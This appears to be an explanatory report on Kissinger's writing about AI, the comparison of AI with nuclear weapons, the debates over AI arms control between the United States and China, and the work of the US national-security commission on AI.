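# Henry Kissinger's influence on elite and national-security thinking about AI

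## What did Kissinger say about AI, and who listened?

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) was an American diplomat and scholar who served Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford as national-security adviser and secretary of state. He took up artificial intelligence in his nineties. Between 2018 and his death in November 2023, he wrote essays and co-wrote two books about it, and he pressed American and Chinese leaders to discuss it with each other. Some of his work on AI was philosophical, and expressed his fear that people would come to live by conclusions nobody could explain. The rest concerned strategy and drew on the AI–nuclear analogy, the claim that the history of managing nuclear weapons offers lessons for managing AI.

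Officials had reason to listen to Kissinger because he had a record in nuclear strategy and diplomacy that no computer scientist with the same worries could offer. In 1957, as a Harvard academic, he published *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, which argued that the United States needed military options short of all-out nuclear war. In office he negotiated the SALT agreement of 1972, which capped Soviet and American missile forces, and prepared the opening to Communist China that Nixon sealed with a visit to Beijing the same year. Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, went through much the same record when he opened its symposium *The Middle East, Cold War, and Emerging Technologies*. The Council is a membership body at the centre of the American foreign-policy establishment. Chinese leaders were still receiving Kissinger in 2019 and 2023.

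Terms from Kissinger's career recur throughout the AI debate. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening harm that would outweigh any gain from it. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed in return. Arms control means tacit or written limits that rivals accept on weapons to reduce the risk of war or the damage it would do. SALT began a series of such treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026, according to the Harvard Kennedy School. Verification means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, which is easier with missiles than with software because missiles are large and inspectors can count them. Track I dialogue is official talks between governments, while Track II dialogue is between well-connected experts who do not formally represent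 their governments.

### The essay of 2018

Kissinger's interest in AI began at a transatlantic conference, where he was about to skip a session on the subject when the speaker began describing a program that had taught itself Go, a board game more complex than chess, by playing against itself. The sources disagree on the year. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, published in *The Atlantic* in June 2018, Kissinger dated the talk to "three years ago", which gives 2015. *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, a TIME interview from November 2021, places it at the 2016 meeting of Bilderberg, a closed annual conference of European and American politicians, executives and academics. *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers* (Bove, 2023) also gives 2016.

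The essay is probably right. The German broadcaster DW reported that Bilderberg's organisers had put AI on the agenda for 2015, and the expected guests that year included Kissinger, Eric Schmidt of Google and Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind built the Go program AlphaGo. Kissinger also remembered a program that would "soon" challenge the champions, but AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, before the June 2016 meeting.

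His argument in the essay starts from the printing press, which spread the ideas of the Enlightenment, and reason gradually replaced faith as the way people judged what was true. He thought AI had reversed the order of ideas and technology, so that the world now had "a potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy."

Kissinger's boldest claim was that ordinary automation finds the means to objectives people set, whereas AI "deals with ends; it establishes its own objectives." Taken literally, this was wrong in 2018. In his own example, AlphaGo, the designers chose the goal of winning and the program found only the moves. Three years later, appearing with Kissinger at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*, Schmidt conceded that people still told AI what to work on. He guessed that machines able to set their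 own problems were about fifteen years away. AI agents in 2026 work for hours or days and choose many intermediate goals along the way, but a person normally still gives them the task. The weaker claim that a system may end up pursuing something its makers didn't intend has held up better. Schmidt gave the example of a social media company whose software learns to maximise outrage when the company only set out to maximise revenue.

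Kissinger then set out three dangers. The first was that AI might produce results nobody intended, because it lacks the context to understand its instructions. His example was Tay, a chatbot that was meant to make friendly conversation in the manner of a 19-year-old girl but produced racist abuse. His worry has held up better than his explanation. Current models interpret context far better than Tay did, and more often the problem is that a system understands an instruction but still pursues whatever its training happened to reward.

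Kissinger also wrote that AI might change how people think and what they value. Go players had once hoped to learn something about life from the game, while the machine played only to win, and its victories had changed the game for everyone. This is the hardest of his claims to test, and the essay offers no way to measure it. It was also the one he cared about most. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2021, he said his "deepest concern" was that people would leave the final conceptual thinking to AI and lose the habit of grappling with one problem for years, a habit that had produced quantum mechanics.

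Finally, Kissinger warned that AI might reach its goal and be unable to explain how. A chatbot in 2026 will explain anything at length, but researchers cannot yet reliably tell whether the explanation matches the computation that produced the answer, so his concern still applies in a form he did not foresee.

One passage has aged badly. Kissinger suspected that "artificial intelligence" was a misnomer, since the machines did not think but performed "unprecedented memorization and computation." All software computes, and memorisation does not fit even his next example, AlphaZero, which started with the rules of chess and no human games, and within hours was playing in a style new to the game. By 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so there was no stored proof to recall. One can still deny that any of this is thinking in the human sense,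 but that is now a dispute about the meaning of thinking rather than the machines' abilities.

He closed by asking for a presidential commission of "eminent thinkers" to develop a national vision. That year Congress instead created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which focused on security rather than philosophy.

### What the two books added

Kissinger signed the essay alone, but it is harder to say which ideas in the books are his. Schmidt arranged seminars for him with four or five people every three or four weeks. Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at MIT, joined towards the end, and the three men then met every Sunday afternoon for a year, as Kissinger told TIME. They published *The Age of AI* in 2021.

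The book developed the essay's warning into something closer to a theory of knowledge. Kissinger told TIME that in the world he grew up in, each piece of evidence supported the next, but with AI "you come up with a conclusion which is correct. But you don't know why." The book's best example is halicin, an antibiotic. To search some 100 million compounds, MIT researchers built one neural network to generate candidate drugs and another to grade them by how much they differed from existing antibiotics. The drug appears to work. When Schmidt told this story at the Council, Kissinger interrupted to say that the scientists did not know why it worked and could not have found it without the machine. He and his co-authors believed such cases marked the start of a new epoch, in which people's perception of reality would change as much as it had in the passage from faith to reason, and faster.

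Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher (2021) had also stopped referring to memorisation, without comment. In *Machines Don't Blink*, a *Newsweek* article that accompanied their book, they credited game-playing programs with "not-quite-human concepts" of Go and chess.

Kissinger and Schmidt offered few remedies. At the Council, Kissinger proposed a national group of leading figures, studies by companies of what their inventions imply, and talks between countries, above all about automated weapons. In a GZERO Media interview, *We have to control AI before it controls us*, Schmidt acknowledged that the only solution the book could propose for the AI that runs social media was to get people other than computer scientists into a room. Kissinger recalled that when nuclear weapons were new, worried professors from Harvard, MIT and Caltech met on most Saturday afternoons, and "they came up with the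 arms-control idea." He thought small groups of clever people could do the same for AI.

*Genesis*, written with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former research chief at Microsoft, came out in November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death. Accounts differ on how much of the book is his. According to Losey's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, Schmidt has said that Kissinger led the writing and finished the last chapter a week before he died. The tribute at the front of the book describes a smaller role, according to the Kirkus Reviews review of *Genesis*, saying that he "closely mentored" the other two.

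By then Schmidt had introduced Kissinger to Hassabis and to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Kissinger had asked to try Amodei's latest models. Amodei told him to think of a question, and Kissinger asked for the design of a new religion that would spread rapidly. According to Schmidt, the answer made Kissinger fully grasp the power of AI for the first time.

*Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024) departs from its predecessor on a large point. In 2021 Kissinger and Schmidt had both insisted that people must stay in control, but *Genesis* says that in diplomacy and defence some of AI's risks "can be managed successfully only by AI itself." It imagines several superior intelligences holding one another in check, an idea that resembles the European balance of power after Napoleon, the subject of Kissinger's first book. The three writers still wanted humans to keep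 "the power of conscious choice", which is hard to reconcile with relying on AI to manage those risks. They also raised a new question, whether people will become more like machines or machines more like people. They advised against redesigning the human body to keep up, and preferred to teach machines what human beings are, beginning with a definition of dignity, a concept Kissinger drew from Immanuel Kant.

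Reviewers were divided on *Genesis*. Publishers Weekly called it "warmed-over", and Library Journal found no persuasive or scientific argument behind its picture of an unstoppable technology. Coleman (2025), reviewing it for a diplomacy journal in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, admired a "profound collaboration". Perhaps the most exact verdict came from Bayesian Investor, a blogger who follows AI risk, whose *Book review* (2024) said that *Genesis* "lends a bit of authority to concerns about AI."

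### The audience

Kissinger worked through places where officials, executives and academics already met. He reached educated general readers through *The Atlantic* and the foreign-policy establishment through the Council lecture, which he gave over video. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Will Prompt Consideration of What it Means to Be Human* (2021) indicates that the lecture took place on 20 December 2021. The moderator asked about talks with China. The five members who spoke after her asked about machine consciousness, democratic values, the human side of negotiation, brain implants and behavioural economics. If Kissinger hoped to get his listeners thinking about arms control, the members' questions show little sign that he succeeded.

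On 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kissinger spoke at an event at Washington National Cathedral, again by video. He called AI the new frontier of arms control, and said that unless the leading powers found limits "it is simply a mad race for some catastrophe." Anne Neuberger, President Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, was on the panel with Schmidt. Ignatius relayed the warning to newspaper readers in his column *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*, though he had a family connection to the event, which was part of a programme named after his parents.

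ChatGPT then brought AI to wide public attention. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote about it in the *Wall Street Journal* in February 2023. Bove reported that in May Kissinger told CBS he was trying to do "what I did with respect to nuclear weapons". Later that month Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that war between America and China, which history would suggest was inevitable, could be avoided "because of mutually assured destruction and artificial intelligence." His last major article, *The Path to AI Arms Control*, written with Allison, followed in October. The books also drew attention; Noema's global affairs column *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* called the theme of *The Age of AI* "profoundly important".

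It is hard to find officials, diplomats or legislators who say that Kissinger changed their minds. Neuberger is the nearest case, but Ignatius reported only that she echoed his concerns, which she may well have held already. The people who credit him by name tend to be his collaborators, such as Schmidt and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who did so at a December 2025 forum described in almamater.at's *Kissinger and the Future of AI*. Two of the three speakers at the Council on Foreign Relations session on his thought, "From the Nuclear Age to AI", were Allison and Kissinger's biographer Niall Ferguson, who wrote the foreword to *Genesis*. This is weak evidence of influence, but it is not strong evidence against it either, because serving officials seldom say publicly who persuaded them and Kissinger did much of his persuading in private.

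### Two critics

Doug Henwood listened to the Council lecture and was unimpressed. In The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, he complained that the conversation "largely accepted the breathless claims of AI promoters as fact." He argued that chess and Go are narrow games and that driving a car is far harder, noting that a Tesla on "full self-driving" had just tried to steer a reporter into an oncoming truck in Brooklyn. He also pointed out that editors had assembled a much-admired newspaper article by the language model GPT-3 from eight attempts. In the two decades he had watched the field, its great payoff had always seemed close but never arrived.

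It has since arrived. Within five years of GPT-3, language models were doing research mathematics. By 2026 driverless cars from the American company Waymo were giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week on city streets, though Kissinger's 2018 prediction that such cars would be prevalent within a decade still looks too soon. The promoters were closer to the truth about capabilities than Henwood was, but his complaint about Kissinger's sources is harder to dismiss. Kissinger learned about AI from people with a stake in it, and he admitted that he lacked technical competence. He told TIME about a "Deep Think computer" that had learned chess in four hours, apparently meaning AlphaZero. He was not well placed to judge the forecast he backed, even though it proved right. Henwood was also closer to Kissinger than his tone suggests. He ended with a computer scientist's fear that people would hand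 over reasoning to machines unfit for it, which resembles Kissinger's deepest concern.

In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, the philosopher Yuk Hui (2019) challenged the title of Kissinger's essay, asking why more capable machines should mean the end of the Enlightenment. Hui agreed with Kissinger that technology had spread Enlightenment thought. But he argued that the Enlightenment was a political as well as an intellectual movement, which European ships and guns carried across the world, and that modern technology embodies its rationality and continues to universalise it. On this view, Kissinger mistook the Enlightenment's continuation for its end, at the moment when the West began to lose its lead to countries that had learned its techniques.

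Kissinger's best answer is that he was talking about how people justify what they believe, while Hui was talking about how a form of reason spreads. Enlightenment thinkers were supposed to be able to follow and check the reasons for a belief. A society that acts on correct answers without reasons may have all the technology of the Enlightenment but little of its practice. *Genesis* warns of "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". This answer only partly works, because testing is also an Enlightenment habit, and scientists can test a drug like halicin without knowing how the machine found it. Doctors also used effective drugs long before anyone could explain them. The case that AI breaks with the Enlightenment is strongest where nobody can test an answer beforehand, as in a decision about war.

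### Three tests of influence

Many important people heard Kissinger, but that alone does not show that he changed what they thought or did. One test is who credits him, and credit from an official who owed him nothing is stronger evidence than credit from a co-author. Another is whether the idea was already current. In January 2015, before the Bilderberg talk, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts had signed an open letter calling for research on the technology's pitfalls. In January 2017, a conference at Asilomar in California produced 23 principles that well over a thousand AI and robotics researchers later signed. Kissinger's 2018 essay therefore cannot have started the general alarm about AI, though it may have spread the alarm to people who did not read open letters by computer scientists. The third test is what else explains the outcome. Governments were also responding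 to ChatGPT, the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, and their own advisers. Where those would have been enough to produce the same outcome, Kissinger affected at most its timing or emphasis.

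## How did the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons spread, and does it hold?

The comparison with nuclear weapons was the easiest part of Kissinger's thinking about AI to borrow, though several of the people who used it had reached it independently. *The Age of AI*, which he co-wrote, develops the comparison at length in its security chapter, but much of the chapter explains why it fits poorly. The book argues, in passages that Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* discusses, that deterrence and disarmament both depend on each side being able to predict the other. An AI system that flies an aircraft or hunts for targets may follow a logic that no opponent can understand, and even its owners may not know how powerful it is.

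Kissinger put the problem more simply at the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2021, when he said that nuclear technology "was large and could be counted." He also saw a risk in the talks he wanted, which was that a government warning its rival about a danger might teach the rival something it had not yet developed.

The chapter draws more on the habits of nuclear diplomacy than on its treaties. In the passages that Noema quotes, Kissinger and his co-authors wanted leaders of rival powers to talk regularly and compare their military doctrines, and nuclear states to make sure that nobody could hack their command or early-warning systems. They also wanted the major powers to agree on ways to slow a crisis down so that people still made the irreversible decisions. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air-defence officer, correctly judged that a warning of an American missile attack was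 a malfunction. Diplomatic Courier's *Humanity in the Age of AI* uses the case to discuss whether a human would still be there to make that judgement.

The chapter also calls on the major AI powers to use diplomacy and the threat of force to keep the technology from anyone seeking it for "unacceptably destructive purposes". This did not amount to a strategy. Schmidt himself said while discussing the book that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward", as Jaworek reported for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

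### The argument of October 2023

In "The Path to AI Arms Control", Kissinger and Allison argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were able to co-operate during the nuclear arms race because they kept finding interests they shared. Neither wanted other states to get the bomb. Each feared that terrorists might seize a weapon on its own soil, so each built up its security. Because a weapon stolen in one country could also threaten the other, they had reason to tell each other how they guarded their arsenals. Later, mutual assured destruction gave both a further reason to hold back.

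Kissinger and Allison stress that the United States and the Soviet Union began to co-operate before mutual assured destruction, while each side was still trying to win. This matters for AI, where no such stalemate exists. But their evidence is weaker than it looks. One of their examples is the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, yet they also report that by 1962 American intelligence thought Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. The United States was therefore already highly vulnerable when it signed the ban.

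Strategists meanwhile worked out ideas that nobody had needed before 1945. They distinguished a first strike from the retaliation that follows it, and concluded that deterrence requires the will to retaliate as well as the weapons. American planners spread the arsenal across submarines, bombers and land-based missiles so that no single breakthrough could disarm the country. Engineers invented permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a warhead inert until someone enters the right code. Washington also promised to defend its allies, partly so that they would not build bombs of their own. Kissinger and Allison treat this record as proof that people can invent such things under pressure, though they don't offer an AI equivalent for each. Schmidt had complained at the Council that the strategists did this work "after a tragedy, as opposed to before a tragedy", and he hoped for the reverse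 with AI.

Kissinger and Allison concede that AI differs from nuclear weapons at least as much as it resembles them, and they name three differences. First, governments built the bomb, but companies lead in AI, and companies competing for the market will give too little weight to national interests. Second, AI is digital, so outsiders can hardly see what a laboratory has developed or where an army has deployed it, whereas a rival can count missiles. Third, AI moves too fast for the old kind of arms control, which took decades, so limits have to come before countries build AI into their defences. The second difference weakens their case most, because by their own account limits emerged where each side could check on the other, and they never say what would replace counting missiles.

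They drew on the same history to dismiss three proposals then in the news: Elon Musk's six-month pause, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's plan for a global governmental body to control it. They argued that all three would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty, and that no great power that feared for its survival had ever left a new technology to its rival. This is a strong argument against abolition but a weaker one against a pause of only six months. The superpowers observed a moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 until Moscow resumed testing in 1961, which shows that rivals can pause but also suggests that a pause tends to end when one side resumes.

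At the end of the article, Kissinger and Allison ask for an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would differ from the global body they have just rejected because it would inspect the technology rather than own it. The IAEA owns no weapons, and states keep their reactors while its inspectors check that civilian reactors and fuel are not feeding a weapons programme. In 1946 Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, wanted an international authority to be the "sole possessor" of atomic weapons. The United States would have handed over its bombs, and no country could have built its own. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, rejected the plan. Allison (2024), in *National Insecurity of AI*, still recommended a history of that failure to anyone looking for clues about AI.

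The two positions are therefore consistent, though the objection to Marcus works only if he wanted a body that would own or run AI rather than inspect it. The IAEA model has a different weakness, which is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow limited their arsenals through separate treaties, and they relied on satellites and other intelligence to detect cheating on the early ones. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would inspect every country except the United States and China, the two that worried Kissinger and Allison most. Satellites could not make up for the missing inspections, because they cannot show what an AI model is able to do.

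### Who used the comparison, and when

Specialists were applying nuclear history to AI before Kissinger and Allison's article came out. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), Robert Trager, who studies technology governance, drew on the 1946 plan to make a proposal for autonomous weapons. He reasoned that some powerful states would never give up such weapons or admit the inspectors needed to enforce a ban. He suggested letting a few states keep them, which would give those states a reason to stop the weapons from spreading, and offering security guarantees to everyone else. This is close to the bargain that Kissinger and Allison put forward a year later. Trager cites *The Age of AI* once, in a footnote about the technology's general effects. He cites the 2021 report of the NSCAI, the commission Schmidt chaired, for the idea of an AI counterpart to the nuclear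 launch lock.

In October 2022, CNAS, a Washington security think tank, published a study that searched past attempts at arms control, from ancient prohibitions onwards, for lessons about military AI (CNAS 2022). Lamberth and Scharre published a long academic treatment, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, in spring 2023. They recommended Track II talks and thought the United States and China should take the lead. Kissinger and Allison recommended both in October 2023.

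Some writers did pick the idea up from Kissinger. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) discussed the proposal in November, about a month after it appeared, and expressed doubt that Washington could persuade Beijing to help contain AI while American export controls were denying China advanced chips. Kissinger was not the article's only source, since it also describes how Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had looked to nuclear and biological arms control in his own book.

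By 2026, people were comparing AI with nuclear weapons without mentioning Kissinger. In May, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that the United States and China needed an AI version of Cold War non-proliferation. He reached that view after eight days in China, where people kept raising AI safety before he did. Kissinger does not come up in the interview. Two pieces on AI and arms control from that summer do not mention Kissinger either: *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026).

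This is only a handful of articles, but the pattern has a simple explanation. Kissinger and the specialists were both drawing on the strategic studies of the 1950s and 1960s. Schmidt told the Council that "Dr. Kissinger and his colleagues" had developed the doctrines that keep the world safe, which gives Kissinger too much credit. Mark Daley, a computing professor, goes back instead to the 1961 work of Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who described arms control as an enlargement of military strategy. Kissinger probably brought the comparison to people who don't read arms-control journals, but the specialists who write for those journals did not need to get it from him.

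### Ferguson's case for détente

Ferguson (2026), Kissinger's biographer, has made the most direct attempt to continue his argument. The sixteen-page paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, opens with Kissinger's book *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*. Ferguson credits Kissinger with seeing that a threat to start an all-out nuclear war was too dangerous to be believed, though he admits that academic theorists never accepted Kissinger's alternative, limited nuclear war. He writes that the world badly needs someone of Kissinger's breadth to write a book with the same title as the paper.

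Ferguson compares the present to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. His evidence is Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws so well that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. He reckoned that the United States would have such a tool, and China would not, for at least six months. Chinese leaders might reasonably fear an attack and move first, most obviously by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, and with them the factories that make nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. Ferguson thinks this crisis is much closer than most experts assume.

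He proposes détente, the easing of tension that Kissinger pursued with Moscow in the 1970s, based on AI arms control "just as Kissinger recommended". The United States and China would use their joint lead to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading, and the companies would agree to stop releasing ever more powerful models to the public. He adds his own lesson from nuclear history, that people are better at building weapons than at putting a discovery to peaceful use. His evidence is that the world has about 12,300 warheads and 436 working reactors. Warheads and reactors are an odd comparison, but nuclear power did supply less than 4 per cent of the world's energy in 2024.

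Ferguson calls the analogy "admittedly imperfect", and it counts against him on the most important question, whether a rival that is behind will negotiate. The Soviet Union rejected international control in 1946, when it was behind, and Ferguson himself says it would not discuss limits until it had caught up. He argues that China should behave differently and negotiate now, because its weakness leaves it open to attack. He may be right, but this is a guess about Xi Jinping that the Cold War does not support. Negotiators would also have less time. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to eighteen months, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima.

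### The case against

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject arms control for AI and call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapon. Arms control, they argue, works by counting things and capping the number, but the same AI model can draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails and help design a protein without any physical change that an inspector could find. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the paper that contains this argument, based on a conversation with one of them.) Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, made a milder version of the argument to Mallaby. He said that a nuclear weapon looks nothing like a civilian reactor, but AI's military and civilian uses are hard to separate, so it would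 be difficult to define what a treaty forbids.

Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts and agencies would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on arms control. They agree with Ferguson that China has reason to negotiate because it is behind. He sees this as an opportunity, but they object that any limit would slow the United States and let China catch up. They also consider the IAEA a poor model. The agency grew out of President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal of 1953, and some of the technology and trained people that countries obtained under such arrangements ended up in weapons programmes.

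Instead, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making tools and expertise. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody can inspect or cap what matters in AI, because denying a rival chips also requires knowing where the chips go. They note that Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. If chips are that hard to track, export controls are harder to enforce, and so is arms control.

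### What the defenders answer

Lamberth and Scharre had already granted that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and concluded that nuclear weapons are not the best precedent. They preferred the years from 1868 to 1938, when the leading military powers met more than fifteen times to limit the new weapons of the industrial age. Governments could not have banned industry, but they did try to restrict particular uses of it, with mixed results. They banned projectiles that spread poison gas, for example, so Germany released the gas from canisters in the First World War. On this view, countries might be able to ban a specific military use of AI if they could define it well enough. Lamberth and Scharre also found that states mostly give up weapons they don't value much, as they did with chemical but not nuclear arms, which suggests that the most capable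 AI will be hard to limit.

The defenders respond to concerns about cheating by arguing that arms control never depended on trust. Mallaby points out that the United States made agreements with Nikita Khrushchev, who had put missiles in Cuba. Lamberth and Scharre think countries comply chiefly because they fear that rivals will respond to a violation with one of their own. Trager argues that even a broken agreement can be worth having. The Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons on a large scale, but he thinks the ban still made those weapons matter less in world affairs.

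Fear of retaliation in kind does little to deter a violation that nobody would notice. Lamberth and Scharre noted that a country could pass an inspection and then update its software once the inspectors had left. They were more hopeful about monitoring hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Daley agrees that a large training run is visible, since it needs power, cooling and a great deal of equipment in one place. But one site may serve commercial, scientific and secret military work, so an inspector checking for a forbidden run could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computers and where its bottlenecks are. The inspected country then restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

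Daley recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it was prepared to accept, not on a scientific calculation. The treaty of that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors. For AI, Daley would accept less than a cap: the two countries would declare large training runs in advance so that neither surprised the other.

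He calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". The techniques for checking an agreement carry over from nuclear weapons to AI, but the reason for making one may not. Some nuclear treaties rested on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leader would have no such reason to hold back. This problem is more fundamental than the complaint that China would cheat, because it would exist even if both countries were honest. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a later proposal to deter a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage, is meant to address it.

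Shaw and his colleagues, specialists in nuclear and biological weapons, respond to the problem of speed by proposing "anticipatory arms control", meaning restraint before a technology has settled into military use. In April 2026 they helped bring more than a hundred people from governments, universities and AI companies to Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers later published seven principles, including that people must keep meaningful control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The process treats AI companies as parties to arms control because they decide when and how to release a model. This partly addresses the first difference between AI and nuclear weapons that Kissinger and Allison conceded. However, the principles are not binding, and for some uses it is already too late to act in advance. Ferguson cites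 press reports that the American military used AI to help select targets in its 2026 war with Iran.

Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, considers speed and private ownership real obstacles, but "frequently overstated". Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so an agreement made now would still apply to systems they had not finished adopting. Companies also publish some of their standards and tests, which negotiators can refer to. This argument is persuasive for armed forces, but not for criminals or terrorists, who can use a new model the day they get it.

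### Are there still two AI superpowers?

Kissinger and Allison based their plan on the claim that only the United States and China could train the most sophisticated models, which gave the two countries a "narrow window" to act. The claim still accurately describes who makes the best models. Ferguson could name only one European AI company, France's Mistral, and its most advanced model ranked 114th on the list he consulted.

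Possession is another matter, because some companies publish their models for anyone to download. Lamberth and Scharre noted in 2023 that an open equivalent of the language model GPT-3 had taken 14 months to appear, and one of the image generator DALL·E had taken 15. In May 2026 Mallaby told The Wire China that China, whose companies tend to publish their models, was only six months behind. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate of six to 18 months for equivalents of Mythos, which covers downloadable models as well as foreign ones. That range runs from less than half the wait for an open equivalent of GPT-3 to somewhat longer than it.

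The nuclear age has no parallel to the release of downloadable AI models, since no government gave away finished warheads a few months after building its own. A downloaded model is less useful to someone with few chips, because the newest systems perform better with more computing power, but nobody can recall it. Non-proliferation was the interest Washington and Moscow shared most easily, and with AI it is the one governments have the least time to act on.

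The two governments could still cut off most of the supply, because few companies produce models of this quality. Mallaby wants them to agree that neither will allow the most dangerous models to be downloaded. The head of one Chinese AI company told him that the company might not be able to keep publishing its models for much longer. Mallaby worries that Beijing might restrict a model like Mythos at home but still let the downloadable version go abroad.

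## What did Eric Schmidt and Graham Allison do with his ideas?

In August 2018 Congress created the NSCAI, which Schmidt went on to chair. Kissinger had asked for a presidential commission on AI in an essay that year, but a House bill proposing a commission came before the essay. Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* on 20 March, and the U.S. Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* followed on 9 May. Kissinger's essay appeared in the June issue of *The Atlantic* and was online by 18 May, when the culture blog Boing Boing (2018) quoted its appeal for a commission. He may have pressed the idea privately before then, but Stefanik did not mention him when she recalled the commission's origins at a hearing in September 2020, according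 to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021).

The essay could still have influenced the version that Congress passed in August as part of the annual defence bill, but if it did, the effect was the opposite of what Kissinger wanted. Stefanik's draft had included economic security and privacy protection among the subjects for study. According to an internal NSCAI summary released under freedom-of-information law, the version that passed replaced economic security with "defense", dropped the item on privacy, and limited the commission's work on AI ethics to uses related to national security and defence.

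Kissinger had wanted "eminent thinkers", but the fifteen commissioners included no philosopher or historian. Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell cloud computing to the government, each had a serving executive or research director on the commission. Most of the others were computer scientists or former defence and intelligence officials. Jason Matheny probably had the background closest to Kissinger's concerns, having worked on existential risks at Oxford before running the research agency of the American intelligence services.

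Kissinger had predicted in the essay that governments would be more likely to study AI's uses in security and intelligence than its effect on the human condition. In late 2021, after the NSCAI had closed, he repeated his request in the *Wall Street Journal* with Schmidt and Huttenlocher. MIT News quotes their call for a commission "administered by the government but staffed by many thinkers in many domains," which Schmidt's own commission had not been.

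### What the commission recommended

In March 2021, Schmidt, Work and colleagues summarised the commission's final report for two House committees in their *Joint Written Testimony*. They said China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. They wanted the government to double its spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to keep American chip-making at least two generations ahead of China's. They also wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI widely by 2025.

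Schmidt had been blunter at the hearing six months earlier. "We want America to win," he told the House Armed Services Committee, and he said China was no more than a year or two behind the United States. That was a fair estimate, and the gap has since narrowed to months. China has not overtaken the United States, though the commission's decade has more than four years left.

The commission also made proposals that Kissinger would have recognised. In the chapter summarised as NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, it urged Washington to publicly affirm its existing policy that only human beings may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same pledge from Russia and China. The commission admitted that nobody could verify such a pledge, but thought it could still help. A country might automate its launch decisions because it fears that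 a rival is doing so, even if both would rather keep people in charge, and a pledge could reduce that fear. The commission conceded that a pledge would not sway a government that simply trusts machines more than its own officers. It still wanted AI to help with early warning, where the technology might expose a false alarm. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024.

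The NSCAI wanted talks with China about how AI could cause a crisis to escalate. Beijing had resisted a regular strategic dialogue for nearly a decade, but Chinese experts had recently joined Track II meetings on military AI, and the commission took this as a sign of interest. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It also judged that no technology yet existed to verify limits on AI in weapons, and asked the Defense and Energy departments to develop ways to show, without revealing a system's secrets, that it works as intended. Two years later, Kissinger and Allison offered nothing as specific on verification.

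These proposals appeared about eight months before *The Age of AI*, which also called for regular talks and human control of irreversible decisions. Schmidt had been discussing AI with Kissinger for years by then, so ideas could have passed in either direction. But the commission had also consulted academics, campaign groups and government agencies, and it could draw on existing nuclear policy without Kissinger's help.

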